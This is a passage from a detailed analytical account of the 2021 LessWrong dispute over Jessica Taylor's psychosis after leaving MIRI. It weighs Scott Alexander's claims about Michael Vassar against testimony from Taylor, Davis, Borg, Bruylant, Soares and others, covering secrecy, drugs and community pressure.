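Some of Alexander's case came from knowing the people involved. He had worried about Vassar for years. In 2019, after Salamon published a warning about Vassar, Alexander agreed that Vassar had some brilliant ideas and could lead people astray. So Alexander did not invent the charge in 2021 to protect MIRI. But he passed on a rumor about why Vassar had left the organization, and admitted he did not know whether it was true.

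Alexander's argument was also hard to reconcile with his own view of psychosis. Later in the discussion, he described it as a disturbance of the whole brain and nervous system, with strange thoughts as only one symptom. He wrote that guiding a mildly psychotic person back to reality for a moment was kind, but would not make severe psychosis any less likely. A reader asked why, in that case, spending time with the wrong group could make psychosis more likely. This objection does not apply to drugs or lack of sleep, which act on the brain directly, so Alexander's argument is much stronger where Vassar's friends took drugs on his advice than where they only talked with him.

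### What he said in Vassar's favor, and his first update

Alexander wrote that Vassar had been extremely nice to him and a good influence on his life, and that they were still on cordial terms. Vassar had been "surprisingly gracious" about Alexander's habit of accusing him of causing psychosis. Alexander believed that Vassar did not cause it on purpose and sincerely wanted to help people in a world he considered corrupt. Many intelligent people had worked with Vassar without becoming psychotic.

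He saw no need to shun Vassar, except perhaps in sensitive situations with many vulnerable people. He mainly advised readers to say no if Vassar or someone close to him offered them a lot of drugs and an explanation of why the world was corrupt.

Alexander updated the comment after talking with Vassar, who disagreed with him. The two agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in the same broad part of the rationalist social network. That part included many transgender women, many mathematically minded people and some people whom Vassar had influenced, though Vassar may not have been central to it. They were still trying to work out who had become ill first and how the problems had spread. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others passed on, and Vassar still denied it.

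The original comment described a leader, a method and a supply of recruits. The update claimed considerably less. It described a group of friends in which several people had become ill, with Vassar as the possible source of some of their ideas. It also assumed that the problems had spread from person to person. But friends tend to be similar in age, temperament, drug use and sleeping habits, and many of these friends had the same fears about AI, so several of them could have become ill within a short time without the problems spreading between them.

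### What Davis, Borg and Bruylant said

Besides Taylor, three people who had been psychotic and had some connection with Vassar gave their own accounts. Zack Davis, a writer and programmer in the community, thought his psychotic break in February 2017 was probably one of the cases people had in mind, and wrote that Vassar "had nothing to do with causing" it. Davis had talked and corresponded with Vassar a great deal between 2017 and 2020. He did not remember Vassar ever using the word "jailbreak", and did not find it when he searched Vassar's emails to him.

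Davis confirmed part of Alexander's description. Vassar had often talked with him about how MIRI, CFAR and the community had failed to live up to their purposes, and had sometimes recommended drugs, which Davis remembered as cannabis and psilocybin. Davis had always refused because of his psychiatric history, and strongly disagreed with Vassar about the risks. But he thought it was normal to criticize institutions that had disappointed you and to recommend something you believed would help a friend. He also said that Vassar had visited him in the hospital, which had helped him enormously.

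Davis thought a breakdown could be an understandable reaction to a social scene that had become crazy. Under stress and lack of sleep, someone who could only conform or break down might be better off in the long run after breaking down, Davis argued, even though the breakdown was terrible. This view puts much of the blame on the surroundings and is close to the attitude that worried Alexander, though Davis insisted that breakdowns were not good in any way and would not happen in a saner world.

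Alexander was not persuaded. He conceded that he had not been around for the events of 2017, but said he had emailed Vassar's friends in 2019 to accuse them of making things worse for Davis and ask them to leave him alone for a while. He recalled them answering that it was right to be upset on learning that your entire society was corrupt. He then narrowed his charge, saying that Vassar was very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then suggested that they take drugs. He compared Vassar to someone with a long series of abusive relationships, each of which might look from outside like two people talking. He was struck by "the very high rate" at which conversations with Vassar ended in breakdowns, but he gave no figures, including how many people had talked to Vassar and stayed well, which is needed to calculate a rate.

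Davis suggested that Vassar's choice of friends could explain the pattern. Vassar had told him he looked for people high in psychoticism, a trait in the psychologist Hans Eysenck's theory of personality. People who score high on it tend to be impulsive, unconventional and indifferent to rules, and Eysenck thought they were also more prone to psychosis. If Vassar sought out such people, more of his friends than usual would become psychotic, even if he did them no harm.

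One reader took this as a sign that Vassar had deliberately targeted vulnerable people. Davis replied that everyone looks for an audience likely to understand them. Yudkowsky's supporters, for example, had spent $28,000 giving copies of his Harry Potter novel to winners of mathematics contests, and a critic could accuse them of preying on clever, innocent teenagers. Another reader objected that mathematical talent helps people judge arguments in general, while psychoticism may only make them more willing to accept Vassar's. Davis's point makes it less likely that Vassar caused the illnesses, but it also makes his advice about drugs look more reckless, because he had reason to think the people he advised were at higher risk.

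Devi Borg's testimony was the most favorable to Vassar. According to *Occupational Infohazards*, she reported that Vassar had encouraged her to take fewer drugs, and she and Davis both said he was not the main cause of their psychosis. In her own comment, Borg corrected a false rumor that LaSota had repeated about her, and said the rumor was understandable given how she had behaved around the time of her psychosis. She described a hurtful idea about transgender women that was going around the community then. A person she was dating kept bringing it up. Borg had come to accept the idea as a hidden truth. She thought she had also raised it with Vassar or Salamon, but was less certain.

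The case of Eric Bruylant, who had attended CFAR events, gave Alexander's explanation the most support. Bruylant's delusions centered on Vassar, and when police arrested him he was carrying a notebook in which he had repeatedly written that Vassar was God and that Vassar was the Devil. The delusions came partly from a conversation in which Bruylant had defended effective altruism and Vassar had told him that his "pattern must be erased from the world".

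Most of the influence was indirect, however. For months Bruylant had been having intense psychological conversations with a woman who later joined Vassar's circle. She encouraged him to build a mental model of her and interact with it, and once described what they were doing as "roleplaying an unfriendly AI". She also told him about a conversation with Vassar on how to "fix" Salamon, which disturbed him deeply. During the episode he believed that someone connected with Vassar had given him LSD. By the time he wrote his account, he no longer believed this, though he could not entirely rule it out. Two commenters who had looked into the case at the time had found no evidence of drugs.

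Bruylant also listed other causes, including severe physical and mental stress and the strain of concluding that humanity was heading for a catastrophe that would kill everyone he cared about. He thought what he had described might not have had such serious consequences without his other problems. He did not directly blame Vassar, who could hardly have foreseen what happened, but he hoped Vassar would be more careful. When someone suggested that he had invented a Vassar in his own head on very little evidence, he agreed that he had based his mental model on limited information, and added that he had built it because Vassar was deeply committed to challenging people's sense of reality and very good at it.

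These three know much more about their own cases than Alexander did, though people who have been psychotic may be wrong about why, and Davis had reasons to be loyal to a friend who had visited him in the hospital. None of them described the sequence at the center of Alexander's argument, in which Vassar makes someone distrustful, then drives them into psychosis by giving them drugs. Bruylant's account supports a looser claim, that Vassar's ideas and manner could contribute to a breakdown in someone already under great strain, even if they reached that person through someone else.

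### Whether there was a group

Alexander wrote of "the Vassarites" as if they were an organization with doctrines and recruits. Asked what the word meant, one commenter said the group was informal but more than friends who spent time together. Its members shared many concepts, terms and opinions, much like people in the startup world. Nobody governed it, and Vassar had no authority except his reputation and his ability to persuade. The closest thing to an institution was Median Group, a small research project run by friends, and the commenter had heard or read two thirds of its listed members say Vassar had strongly influenced their thinking. A member of the circle agreed with this description. A person who sometimes shared a house with Vassar had never seen or heard of a formal group, and knew him as someone who introduced people to one another.

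Vassar's circle was a group of friends, with no organization that could adopt a policy on drugs or psychiatric treatment, so it is harder to say who is responsible for what. When Alexander wrote that "the Vassarites" discouraged treatment, he might have meant Vassar, several of his friends or one person on one occasion. A commenter gave the claim some support, recalling that many people in the circle would bring up the evils of involuntary commitment for no apparent reason. By the time someone became psychotic, the commenter wrote, that person no longer trusted psychiatry or anyone who might turn to it for help. A circle of friends could plausibly make an illness worse in this way, whatever had started it.

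Many readers had met Vassar, and their impressions varied widely. One found him very charismatic and needed some time to "shake off the fairy dust" and notice that much of what he had said was absurd. Another said he made claims that were hard to refute on the spot, then changed the subject before anyone could think about them. A commenter who had trained in a monastery believed that Vassar had helped people and made some difficult things clearer, but found a "poison" of cynicism and paranoia in how he and his friends described the world. Others just thought he had interesting opinions. In the earlier discussion, an admirer had listed what she had learned from him, including that most people are too afraid of social disapproval and that good projects fail to happen because people are too mistrustful to believe in them.

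One reader who had talked with Vassar thought his ideas had done more damage than his charisma. Many rationalists considered themselves good people because they worked on AI safety or gave to effective charities. Vassar argued persuasively that these efforts were failing or dishonest, and someone who believed him might conclude that they themselves were evil. The reader had seen several people describe this feeling in connection with Vassar. If the theory is right, those who had built most of their identity around such work should have been affected worst, and outsiders could in principle check whether they were.

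The theory also combines the two explanations. People would learn from the institutions and the movement around them that their worth depended on saving the world, and then hear from Vassar that they were not saving it. In 2017 Taylor believed solving the alignment problem was uniquely her job, and during her psychotic episode she believed she was evil.

### Vassar's exclusion and Salamon's apology

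Before Taylor wrote, Alexander had already banned Vassar from meetups of *Slate Star Codex* readers, partly because of the concerns he raised in his comment. A community space in Berkeley had also banned Vassar, for what Alexander called "somewhat unrelated reasons". But a person who helped organize meetups in Berlin, where Vassar lived for a time, had never heard of Alexander's ban, and in 2020 Vassar was still the main speaker at an online meetup for the blog's readers, which Alexander had not organized. Alexander said he had posted the ban on his blog but had not publicized it much because he did not want to destroy Vassar's reputation.

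Salamon had contributed to the exclusion. For years she had encouraged people to listen to Vassar even when they complained about his arguments. In February 2019 she wrote that she regretted this. She said he told people exaggerated things about how special they were, and that her recommendations had led to considerable damage, which she did not describe. People cited her comment as a reason to avoid him, and by her own account it played a role in several community decisions.

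She revised it in November 2020. She no longer advised people in general to avoid Vassar, because she now thought he was trying to help himself and others toward the truth. But she wrote that he still seemed to "precipitate psychotic episodes" in people he talked to "surprisingly often".

In August 2021, two months before Taylor's essay, Salamon apologized for her part in Vassar's exclusion. She still wished he would yell less, but she now considered the exclusion unjust and harmful to both him and the community. He had been criticizing her and many others intensely, and she had disliked how this eroded her political support and the story she told herself to keep doing her work. This had not been her conscious reason for the 2019 comment, but she was sure it had influenced her, and thought she should have disclosed it as people disclose a conflict of interest. She wrote that she had also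 come to believe communities should protect adults from manipulation by giving them more information, rather than by telling them whom to avoid.

Salamon's apology supports the suspicion that people blamed Vassar partly because he was a critic. She was influential and had warned the community about him with mixed motives, and later accusers may have relied on her warning. But she apologized for her motives and for the exclusion, and did not say she had been wrong about the psychotic episodes. Her November 2020 statement is notable because she made it after her opinion of Vassar had improved, though it gives only her impression, without names or numbers.

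### Taylor's dilemma

Taylor replied to Alexander that some readers were being inconsistent. They had congratulated themselves that rationalists were saner than people at Leverage Research, who feared that others could plant harmful objects in their minds and had separated friends because of that fear. Yet the same readers now believed that Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them, and wanted to keep him away from his friends.

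Taylor argued that if people cannot influence one another's minds in such powerful and subtle ways, then the people at Leverage were wrong to fear it, but the charge against Vassar also has "no merit", especially in cases where he had rarely spoken to the person or had only influenced a friend of theirs. If they can, the charge is plausible, but so are some of Leverage's claims, and its members were trying to understand something extremely important. Talk of "auras" would then be a reasonable first attempt at a theory, and it would make little sense to call people crazy for using such words. Taylor thought Alexander took whichever side suited him, dismissing strange influences when he discussed Leverage and relying on them when he discussed Vassar.

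Alexander agreed that this was "very awkward". He wanted to believe that adults can use reason to judge what they hear, and thought this was usually a good approximation. But he thought the idea of a cult already requires exceptions, because members of a group like Heaven's Gate, most of whom died together in 1997, should have been able to reason their way out and did not. He hated admitting this, because once people accept that others can lose the ability to judge for themselves, an evangelical family can decide that a son who has become an atheist is in a cult and needs to be kidnapped and deprogrammed. For that reason he did not want to isolate Vassar from his friends. He allowed that the real cause might be a virus that went around at a party, but until that was shown he did not think anyone should ignore the connection with Vassar. When Taylor pressed him, he admitted that he was being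 somewhat inconsistent, and said he preferred that to making his views consistent too early and getting them wrong.

Other commenters argued both sides. One thought that a cult needs an institution. Leverage had kept its members busy for 75 hours a week, leaving them little time to think, whereas someone who had a few conversations with Vassar could go home and consider them alone. Another argued that anyone who could not decide for themselves whether to spend time with Vassar was already in a psychiatric emergency, and that keeping him away from "vulnerable people" denied them the right to choose their friends. A reader whose father had been an alcoholic disagreed, because his father had desperately wanted someone else to make one decision for him, whether to drink.

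A different reply was that people might vary widely in their power to influence others, so it could be silly to worry about 99.99 percent of them and sensible to worry about the rest. Alexander's position would be consistent if Vassar belonged to that tiny minority. Someone answered that there must then be a reason why a few people have such power, that this reason would be worth investigating, and that some members of Leverage might have the power too.

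The reply about rare individuals removes the contradiction, but it gives no reason to think that Vassar is one of them. A better answer to the dilemma is that Taylor treats the size of an influence and how it works as a single question. People can do one another great harm by ordinary means, such as persuading a friend to take a powerful drug, to distrust those who would notice that something was wrong, or to stay away from doctors. None of this requires auras or implanted objects, so it does not make Leverage's theories any more plausible. Alexander had also blamed drugs and distrust together, so he did not need to show that talk alone was enough to cause the harm.

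This answer also weakens Alexander's case because Vassar was not the only one persuading people of frightening things. Taylor's colleagues at MIRI told her that AI might come soon and that talking openly about it endangered the world. Salamon led exercises after which some people felt in their gut that everyone might die. If Alexander accepts that ordinary persuasion can help make a vulnerable person ill, he cannot apply this to Vassar and rule it out for MIRI and CFAR. He would have to show that Vassar's influence was stronger or more dangerous than theirs, and the best reason he gave was the drugs. But Davis had refused them, and Borg remembered Vassar advising her to take fewer.

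### The effect on readers

Most readers who voted seem to have found Alexander convincing, since the score of Taylor's essay fell so far after his comment appeared. A LessWrong score is votes for minus votes against, with more weight given to established users, so the fall could reflect many voters or a smaller number of established ones. It does not show which of his claims they believed. Some may have accepted the whole theory about drugs and psychosis, while others may only have felt that Taylor should have told them more about Vassar.

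Yudkowsky's complaint that the omission was misleading has some merit. Readers trying to judge what caused the writer's breakdown would want to know that she had been close to a persuasive critic of her employer who also recommended psychedelics to some of his friends. The omission would matter even if Vassar had done her no harm, because it kept readers from considering whether he had.

One commenter went further and called Taylor an unreliable narrator, because her story seemed to change completely once Vassar was in it. Taylor replied that her essay had mentioned both Vassar and the wider talk of corruption. She conceded that she could have connected the two more clearly, but did not think it would have changed the essay much. She argued that people who come to see their surroundings as abusive have almost always talked with others who encouraged them to look at the bad side. Such conversations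 don't show that the criticism is false. That is a good answer to people who dismissed her claims about MIRI because of whom she knew, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, who complained about missing information.

Some readers also wanted harsher measures than Alexander had recommended. One wrote that blame and ostracism were the least the community should do. Taylor answered that none of the women LaSota had described as harmed by Vassar, herself included, wanted him ostracized. She wrote that they had all talked to other people too, including Salamon, and that Vassar had helped them "in ways no one else did".

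LessWrong's administrators concluded that their voting system handled such arguments badly. *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* says they asked Taylor's permission to test a different system on one of her posts, with separate scores for a comment's overall value and for whether readers agreed with it. A commenter there thought that to understand Alexander's criticism of Vassar, people first had to consider how hard it is for both friends and professionals to help someone through a breakdown.

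## Taylor's second account, December 2021

Taylor answered Alexander on 18 December 2021 with *Occupational Infohazards*, a post of roughly 13,000 words about what had made her ill. An infohazard is true information thought likely to cause harm if it spreads. She wrote that the main problem at MIRI was having to think about infohazards while being unable to discuss them with most people, and hearing false or misleading reasons for the silence. She considered this a bigger problem than the ideas themselves, although her title suggests that the hazard of working at MIRI was exposure to dangerous ideas.

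Taylor disclosed that Vassar was her friend and that she had a "political motive" to stop people from singling him out, which she thought had made her write more like a lawyer. She said he had commented on a draft but had not prompted her to write it. Other friends helped edit the post, and one helped write the short paragraph that sums up her case. Taylor said she could not have written that paragraph herself, and included it because it seemed true on reflection, even if it was hard to prove. The paragraph contains some of the post's strongest claims, so the detailed recollections further down are better evidence.

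### From the work to the delusions

Taylor's explanation starts with her job. MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy, including the possibility that an AI would cause suffering on an enormous scale. A small mistake could lead to this. If developers gave an AI a precise description of human values and an error reversed its sign, the AI would try to bring about the worst world it could. Yudkowsky had written about this danger and suggested safeguards, such as not giving an AI a full description of human values. Taylor also remembered Soares drawing a graph of how good the future would be for different degrees of alignment. It showed a future of about zero value if the AI had hardly any grasp of human values, a terrible future if its grasp was nearly right, and a good future only if its grasp was excellent.

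A commenter doubted that anyone at MIRI had told her to imagine such futures in detail. Taylor agreed that nobody had, but said the research had implied it. Soares recalled mentioning "hellscapes" only rarely, usually when someone else raised the subject, and then explaining why he did not worry about them. He thought people who could aim an AI close enough to human values to create a hell could probably aim it exactly right, just as an archer who can hit a quarter on the far side of the moon can probably hit a dime. He had never thought about such outcomes in depth and advised others not to.

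Jack Gallagher, a friend of Taylor's who had worked at MIRI and left at the same time, also thought that colleagues would have disapproved of dwelling on the details. He called the content of the research a red herring, and Taylor partly agreed. She had planned to write only that these scenarios might have contributed to her illness, until an early reader persuaded her to put it more strongly. This is the weakest part of her explanation. But Soares conceded that blunt talk about disasters might trigger psychotic episodes in people predisposed to them. He had talked that way in private because he disliked the pressure to use harmless examples, such as a robot that breaks a lamp while vacuuming. He had since learned of the risk, and found it a much better reason for restraint.

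Taylor then came to believe that she might cause the catastrophe herself. If a few researchers could decide the future, she reasoned, it mattered a great deal whether she was a good person, because someone with even a little malice might ruin everything on a whim. Her worry grew worse because MIRI was keeping information from its own researchers. This seemed to her to make more sense if the researchers had bad motives than if they had good ones, so she began to examine her own.

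Soares partly recognized this way of thinking. He believed that people alive today, and AI researchers especially, had an extreme ability to affect the future. But he did not think MIRI's researchers were likely to cause astronomical harm, and he would not have blamed them more than other people if humanity destroyed itself. He remembered telling Taylor that she could disagree with him and should develop her own views. He had known she was under pressure and had tried to counteract it, but he wrote that he had clearly failed.

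Her thoughts about evil also had sources outside MIRI. She had read Alexander's novel *Unsong*, which vividly describes hell, and the psychiatrist M. Scott Peck's work on evil. Her friends discussed "breaking" people to make them see things they were avoiding. In the months before she became ill, she was trying to overcome her social conditioning and accept parts of herself that might be dangerous.

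The third step was pressure to keep silent. Taylor wrote that people constantly urged her to consider the harm that publishing might do, but never the good it might do or the harm of concealment. The best example she could think of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health was a referral to Salamon for advice on coping with keeping secrets. She did not go. She doubted that Salamon would put her interests above political loyalties, and she thought the offer amounted to teaching her to shut up better.

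This time Soares discussed the rule against asking colleagues about their work. He remembered it coming from the researchers, some of whom wanted to do private projects and wondered whether even the list of participants should be secret. They kept returning to such questions "like moths to a flame", so he told them to come to him if they had trouble and let everyone get back to work. Taylor remembered hearing the rule at a meeting as an instruction from above. She had complained about it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. Soares and Taylor disagree about who started the rule and how strict it was, but his account makes it likely that some version of it existed.

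Taylor had also heard a frightening rumor from a Google employee that researchers at MIRI's predecessor had once discussed assassinating AI developers who came too close to success. She had never heard such a discussion herself, and did not claim that anyone had made concrete plans. Duncan Sabien, who by then worked for MIRI, objected that she wrote, a paragraph later, as if the discussions had certainly taken place. She replied that a later conversation with someone from MIRI had made her think the rumor was probably true. But she also told Soares that she had misjudged the danger and been more afraid than she needed to be.

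Fourth, she could not check the claims that justified all this. MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors, saying its work might decide the fate of the world. It treated the evidence for that as too dangerous to share, along with the evidence of the danger. Taylor called this "a black hole at the center of the organization". She pointed out that secret knowledge can still be tested. Some mathematicians in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries hid their methods but showed they had them by winning public contests.

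One critic answered that people who knew how to build AGI would never reveal it by winning bets, since the whole point of MIRI's secrecy was to keep that knowledge from spreading. Taylor replied that they then shouldn't expect anyone to believe them. Her reply is reasonable, because MIRI wanted her to choose her research partly based on its expectations about AGI. Gallagher wrote that people he and Taylor respected had decided the world would end "uncomfortably soon" and had made it extremely hard for the two of them to check their work. Another commenter had noticed this secondhand at the time and thought it had done real harm to the community.

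The last step was the delusions Taylor had while psychotic. She believed that she might have started World War III, that she was creating hell, and that everyone around her was taking part in a cover-up. She also thought her state of mind might be an infohazard that people ought to hide. She seriously considered suicide, then decided that her death would do others more harm than her survival. The delusions closely match the earlier steps, which makes her explanation persuasive.

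### The conversation about building AGI

One of Taylor's examples of an uncheckable claim came from a conversation with Soares in 2017. As she remembered it, he told her that the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already out there and that someone just had to put them together. He would not say how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out and said she was capable of it.

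She had studied machine learning at university and knew the task was far beyond her. She called it a "completely ridiculous expectation" and compared it to a machine learning class whose final project is to design a working AGI without hints from the teacher or the other students. She concluded that MIRI wanted her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge as a condition of joining an inner circle of people paid to use such knowledge for everyone else's benefit.

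Soares thought Taylor had combined two different things. The first was a remark he made during an argument about AGI timelines. He remembered her saying that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, while he argued that nobody could be confident of this without knowing what was still missing. In exasperation, he said that, for all anyone knew, researchers had already published the missing insights and only had to assemble them. He did not think this was particularly likely, but he wanted her to admit that it was possible.

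The second was an exercise Soares had been recommending for a couple of years. Every six months or so, a researcher would open a text file and try to outline a program for a safe AGI, ignoring limits on computing power. The attempt would fail, but the place where the researcher got stuck would show which problem to work on next. Soares recalled Taylor suggesting similar exercises to people who might join MIRI. He guessed that he had described the exercise too briefly and that she had taken it as a request for a design that would work. He wrote that he had never believed she could produce one, and had never meant to imply that he had one himself.

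Several commenters had interpreted the request much as Soares did, even without knowing about the exercise. One would have taken it as an invitation to think about which abilities current systems lacked, such as a longer memory, and how to add them. Another thought a "working AGI design" could just mean a promising direction for research, since AI researchers are often wildly overconfident about their ideas. A third suspected a serious misunderstanding, because it made no sense for Soares to withhold a dangerous secret and then encourage her to discover it. A fourth would have guessed that the boss hoped to repeat the story of George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics that he had mistaken for homework.

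Taylor answered that for decades people had been inventing AGI designs that did not work, as she had herself as a student, so one more would be no evidence that the pieces were already available. If Soares set her the task to support his claim, she argued, he must have meant a design that would work, and he must have thought he had already found one. She called this a Gricean implicature, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the remark is relevant to the conversation.

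The argument is sound only if the task was meant to support the claim. If Soares made the remark to argue a point about uncertainty, and recommended the exercise to help her research, then neither implied that he had a secret design. His version also removes the contradiction that the third commenter had noticed. But he too was reconstructing a conversation from four years earlier, and he was not sure which one she meant.

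Taylor added his corrections to her post. Her summary had originally said that MIRI claimed to know of a working design, and she changed it to say that the exchange had implied this. She still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time, especially since Soares was also saying that AI might come within 20 years.

The exchange is weak evidence that MIRI's leaders pretended to have secret knowledge, and better evidence that secrecy can make a misunderstanding last. A researcher who thinks her boss knows how to build AGI would normally ask him about it, but Taylor believed he was not allowed to tell her. She also wrote that asking for clarification had felt difficult because their relationship was already so tense.

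### What happened in September and October 2017

Taylor's last months at MIRI had been difficult because Soares thought her research had got worse, and the two were meeting more often to try to fix this. He wrote that she chose to leave, but that he would eventually have fired her if her work had not improved. She left in June 2017, and the illness began three to four months later.

It began with a psychedelic trip in Berkeley, and she did not sleep that night. She still visited her family the next day as planned, partly because she wanted to stop worrying so much about what could go wrong. She lost a second night of sleep there and a third after she returned. Then she began to hallucinate. She got lost while walking around town and, with her phone almost out of battery, called Gallagher, who took her to his apartment.

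Friends then looked after her at home for about a week. They wanted her to sleep, and she wrote that they applied some degree of coercion until they thought she was well. This made her anxious about sleeping, which kept her awake. She also spent much of the day in bed, which she thought probably made things worse.

Zack Davis gave Taylor a mathematics test during that week. She answered with a geometric argument about complex numbers, but he wanted an algebraic one because she could have memorized the geometric one. She thought she would have failed the algebraic version even when well, and believed her friends took the result as proof that she could not reason. After that she was more afraid that they would control her instead of trying to understand her. But her thinking does seem to have been impaired, since days later she could not fix a very simple program and became highly distressed.

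Vassar talked with her for less than an hour that week. She found some of his advice useful, especially his suggestion to base her philosophy on people's capacity to know things rather than on whether they were fundamentally good or bad. But he also suggested a medication to help her sleep, and she wrote that it intensified her psychosis. She thought he might have foreseen this if he had considered it more carefully, though the drug was a reasonable quick guess because it also reduces anxiety. A different medication may have contributed to her catatonia, a state in which a person hardly moves or responds.

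A friend called for help when Taylor froze and began to breathe abnormally. The hospital gave her a sedative that unfroze her, and sent her home. Later she left the house at night to find out whether the people in it were keeping her from the outside world. Ben Hoffman found her and walked her back. Someone called her parents, who came the next day and took her to the emergency room. She was catatonic there for about two days before moving to a psychiatric hospital.

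The sequence of events Taylor described counts against a purely institutional explanation. She no longer worked at MIRI, and she had taken a psychedelic and gone three nights without sleep immediately before the hallucinations. She still could not sleep while friends were caring for her. They had no good way to treat the sleeplessness, and at least one medication made her worse. Taylor did not think her friends had handled it perfectly, but she believed they did better than most Berkeley rationalists would have. This does not rule out an earlier contribution from MIRI, because a person who had spent months fearing that she might destroy the world could have been in more danger from a bad trip.

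Gallagher's explanation allows for both. He listed four causes and thought that none of them would have been enough alone:

- the burden of feeling responsible for the far future, together with the belief that MIRI was uniquely important to it
- a tense and divided community in which respected people predicted an early end of the world and others could not check their reasoning
- psychedelics
- a tendency toward psychosis that Taylor already had

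Taylor thought these four accounted for "the vast majority" of what had happened, though she found the last one vague. Her family had a history of bipolar disorder but no known history of psychosis. Gallagher explained that he did not mean family history in particular. He argued that if one person has a problem that others in very similar situations do not, some of the cause must lie in that person, even if nobody knows what it is.

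His view is especially useful because he had worked at MIRI, knew Taylor well and was there when she became ill. He also criticized both sides. He thought Alexander wanted to discredit mystical and psychedelic ideas, while Taylor wanted to say that MIRI's ideas had directly driven her crazy. But he was Taylor's friend and sometimes talked with Vassar, so he was not neutral.

### Her answers to Alexander

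Taylor went through Alexander's claims one by one. Her answers weaken most of them, but several are less decisive than they first appear.

| Alexander's claim | Taylor's answer | Limits of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vassar persuaded people to take drugs. | She had used psychedelics before she talked with him much, partly because other friends suggested it. | This concerns how she started. She agreed that Vassar thought psychedelics could help people think independently. |
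| He made people distrust MIRI and CFAR. | She already felt that people around her were acting harmfully, and talking to him was a relief. | She agreed that talking with him and mutual friends had helped form her suspicious outlook. |
| His circle saw borderline psychosis as a success. | In October 2017 he wrote to Davis, "We really don't want this happening so frequently." | He was writing about a full breakdown. She agreed that he valued milder states. |
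| His circle discouraged treatment. | After a week of home care, mutual friends in touch with Vassar sent her to a hospital. | She was not sure that he took part in the decision. |
| Most people who became psychotic were involved with him or LaSota. | She knew of two former MIRI employees who were not talking with either of them much. | Two exceptions do not refute a claim about most cases. |

Her answer about treatment also seems to conflict with the rest of her post. She wrote that Vassar and their friends had decided to place her in an institution, but in her day-by-day account her parents took her to the emergency room after someone called them. Both could be true if the friends made the call. When a commenter asked whether Vassar was among those who decided, she said she believed he was in the chat where they discussed it. This shows that her friends did not keep her away from psychiatrists,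 though they did wait a week, which she called "at most a mild form" of discouraging treatment.

Taylor also argued that she had needed to be suspicious to do her job. She used the distinction between mistake theory, which treats disagreements as errors that people can correct by talking, and conflict theory, which treats them as struggles between opposing sides. At a research retreat, she had suggested persuading people at DeepMind to care about alignment. She remembered Yudkowsky, Soares and others calling this naive and saying it was better to compete. If MIRI's leaders already saw other AI companies as opponents who could not be persuaded, she wrote, then Vassar had only applied the same thinking to MIRI.

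Soares denied that he thought this way. He had doubted that persuasion would work in time, and expected companies to respond better once someone had solved the alignment problem. Yudkowsky did not remember the conversation. After Taylor described the room and the people in it, he accepted that something like it could have happened, but thought a nuanced discussion at a retreat was very different from what her post suggested.

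Soares also agreed that Taylor had been right to be suspicious of a post he wrote for MIRI when OpenAI was founded. The post sounded more positive than he felt, because he thought an official statement should be polite. When Taylor told him in 2017 that it was misleading, he defended it. In 2021 he said it had been a mistake to publish anything less than fully candid on MIRI's blog, and gave her credit for noticing early. This shows that Taylor could have real reasons for distrust that did not come from Vassar, though it does not show that Soares misled his staff in private.

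Taylor's "highly-uncertain guess" was that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had. She added that blaming individuals was "to some degree nonsensical" because the structure of the situation mattered so much. She mentioned Soares often because he had been her boss, and did not think he had behaved especially badly for someone in authority. Her list of people relevant to the causes also included Carl Jung, the Buddha and Jesus Christ, so being on it is little evidence of how much someone contributed. She did not explain how she had compared Vassar with Soares and Yudkowsky.

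Alexander, who had been researching the subject himself, said that he generally agreed with Taylor's facts about Vassar but not with many of her interpretations. He knew nothing about the atmosphere at MIRI. He agreed that Vassar's ideas and psychedelics were not the only cause of her problems, though they might have contributed, which was a much weaker claim than the one in his October comment.

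They still argued about Taylor's mention of "auras" and "demons". She had understood Alexander to say that such talk was a psychiatric emergency, and objected that many Christians and New Age believers talk about similar things. He explained that he had meant psychosis was the emergency. They agreed that she had needed treatment in October 2017. He also accepted that the way she talked while working at MIRI had not been an emergency if she had shown no other signs of psychosis at the time. Both edited their posts.

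### The objections and her replies

Sabien objected to Taylor writing about MIRI and CFAR as if they were one organization. He thought almost all of her experiences could be traced to one or the other, and that readers needed to know which. He wrote that even "100 hours with CFAR" would mean little, because it mattered which staff members the person had spent them with. With some, the person would probably have a great time, but with Salamon, Pete Michaud or one other colleague, he would want to make sure the person had plenty of support, because those three had stronger effects on people, both good and bad.

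A reader from outside the community was alarmed to learn that a few weeks with someone at CFAR could be risky. Sabien replied that it concerned him too and that he had argued with all three about it. His objection gives the institutional explanation some support, but only for CFAR, not for MIRI, where Taylor worked. The distinction matters because MIRI was responsible for the secrecy rules and the AGI conversation. But the two organizations were not fully separate in Taylor's working life, since MIRI referred her to Salamon for help with keeping secrets.

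Another critic pointed out that Taylor's problems could have come from outside her job. Taylor replied that she had still experienced them at MIRI, whatever their cause, and that she had spent most of her post arguing that her workplace had contributed a lot. Her first point does not answer the objection, because problems she experienced at work could still have had outside causes.

The same critic listed many places in the post where Taylor seemed to present an inference as fact. The most serious was her claim that many people had worked to conceal the circumstances of later deaths in the community because they considered them infohazards. The critic found almost no support for this and thought people just disliked discussing such things. Taylor answered that she had kept one such secret herself, and that people can hide something by directing attention away from it without agreeing to do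 so. Her reply describes one way a community could stay silent, but it is not evidence that many people took part in a cover-up.

Her memory was a further problem. Some subjects she had discussed at MIRI had also appeared in her delusions, and she had recovered some details only recently, by telling the story to someone outside the community. Sabien thought her summaries of other people's remarks were more likely than not to misrepresent what they meant, partly because she tended to report remarks that had surprised or upset her. He suggested she write that someone had said things she "interpreted to mean" something. He also argued that MIRI's policies might have appeared in her delusions only because they were part of her life when she became ill, which would make the close match weak evidence.

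Taylor replied that nobody's memory is perfect, but that people exaggerate how unreliable it is. She could not know what a speaker meant, only what the person said and how a reasonable listener would understand it. She also corrected several details. For example, she had written that Soares complained about Vassar talking to "his" employees. Soares thought she might mean another visitor, and she then said she had heard it secondhand, perhaps from Vassar. Other people confirmed parts of her account, especially that researchers felt a heavy responsibility and could not check important claims. Her memories of exact words deserve less trust than her account of the pressure she felt.

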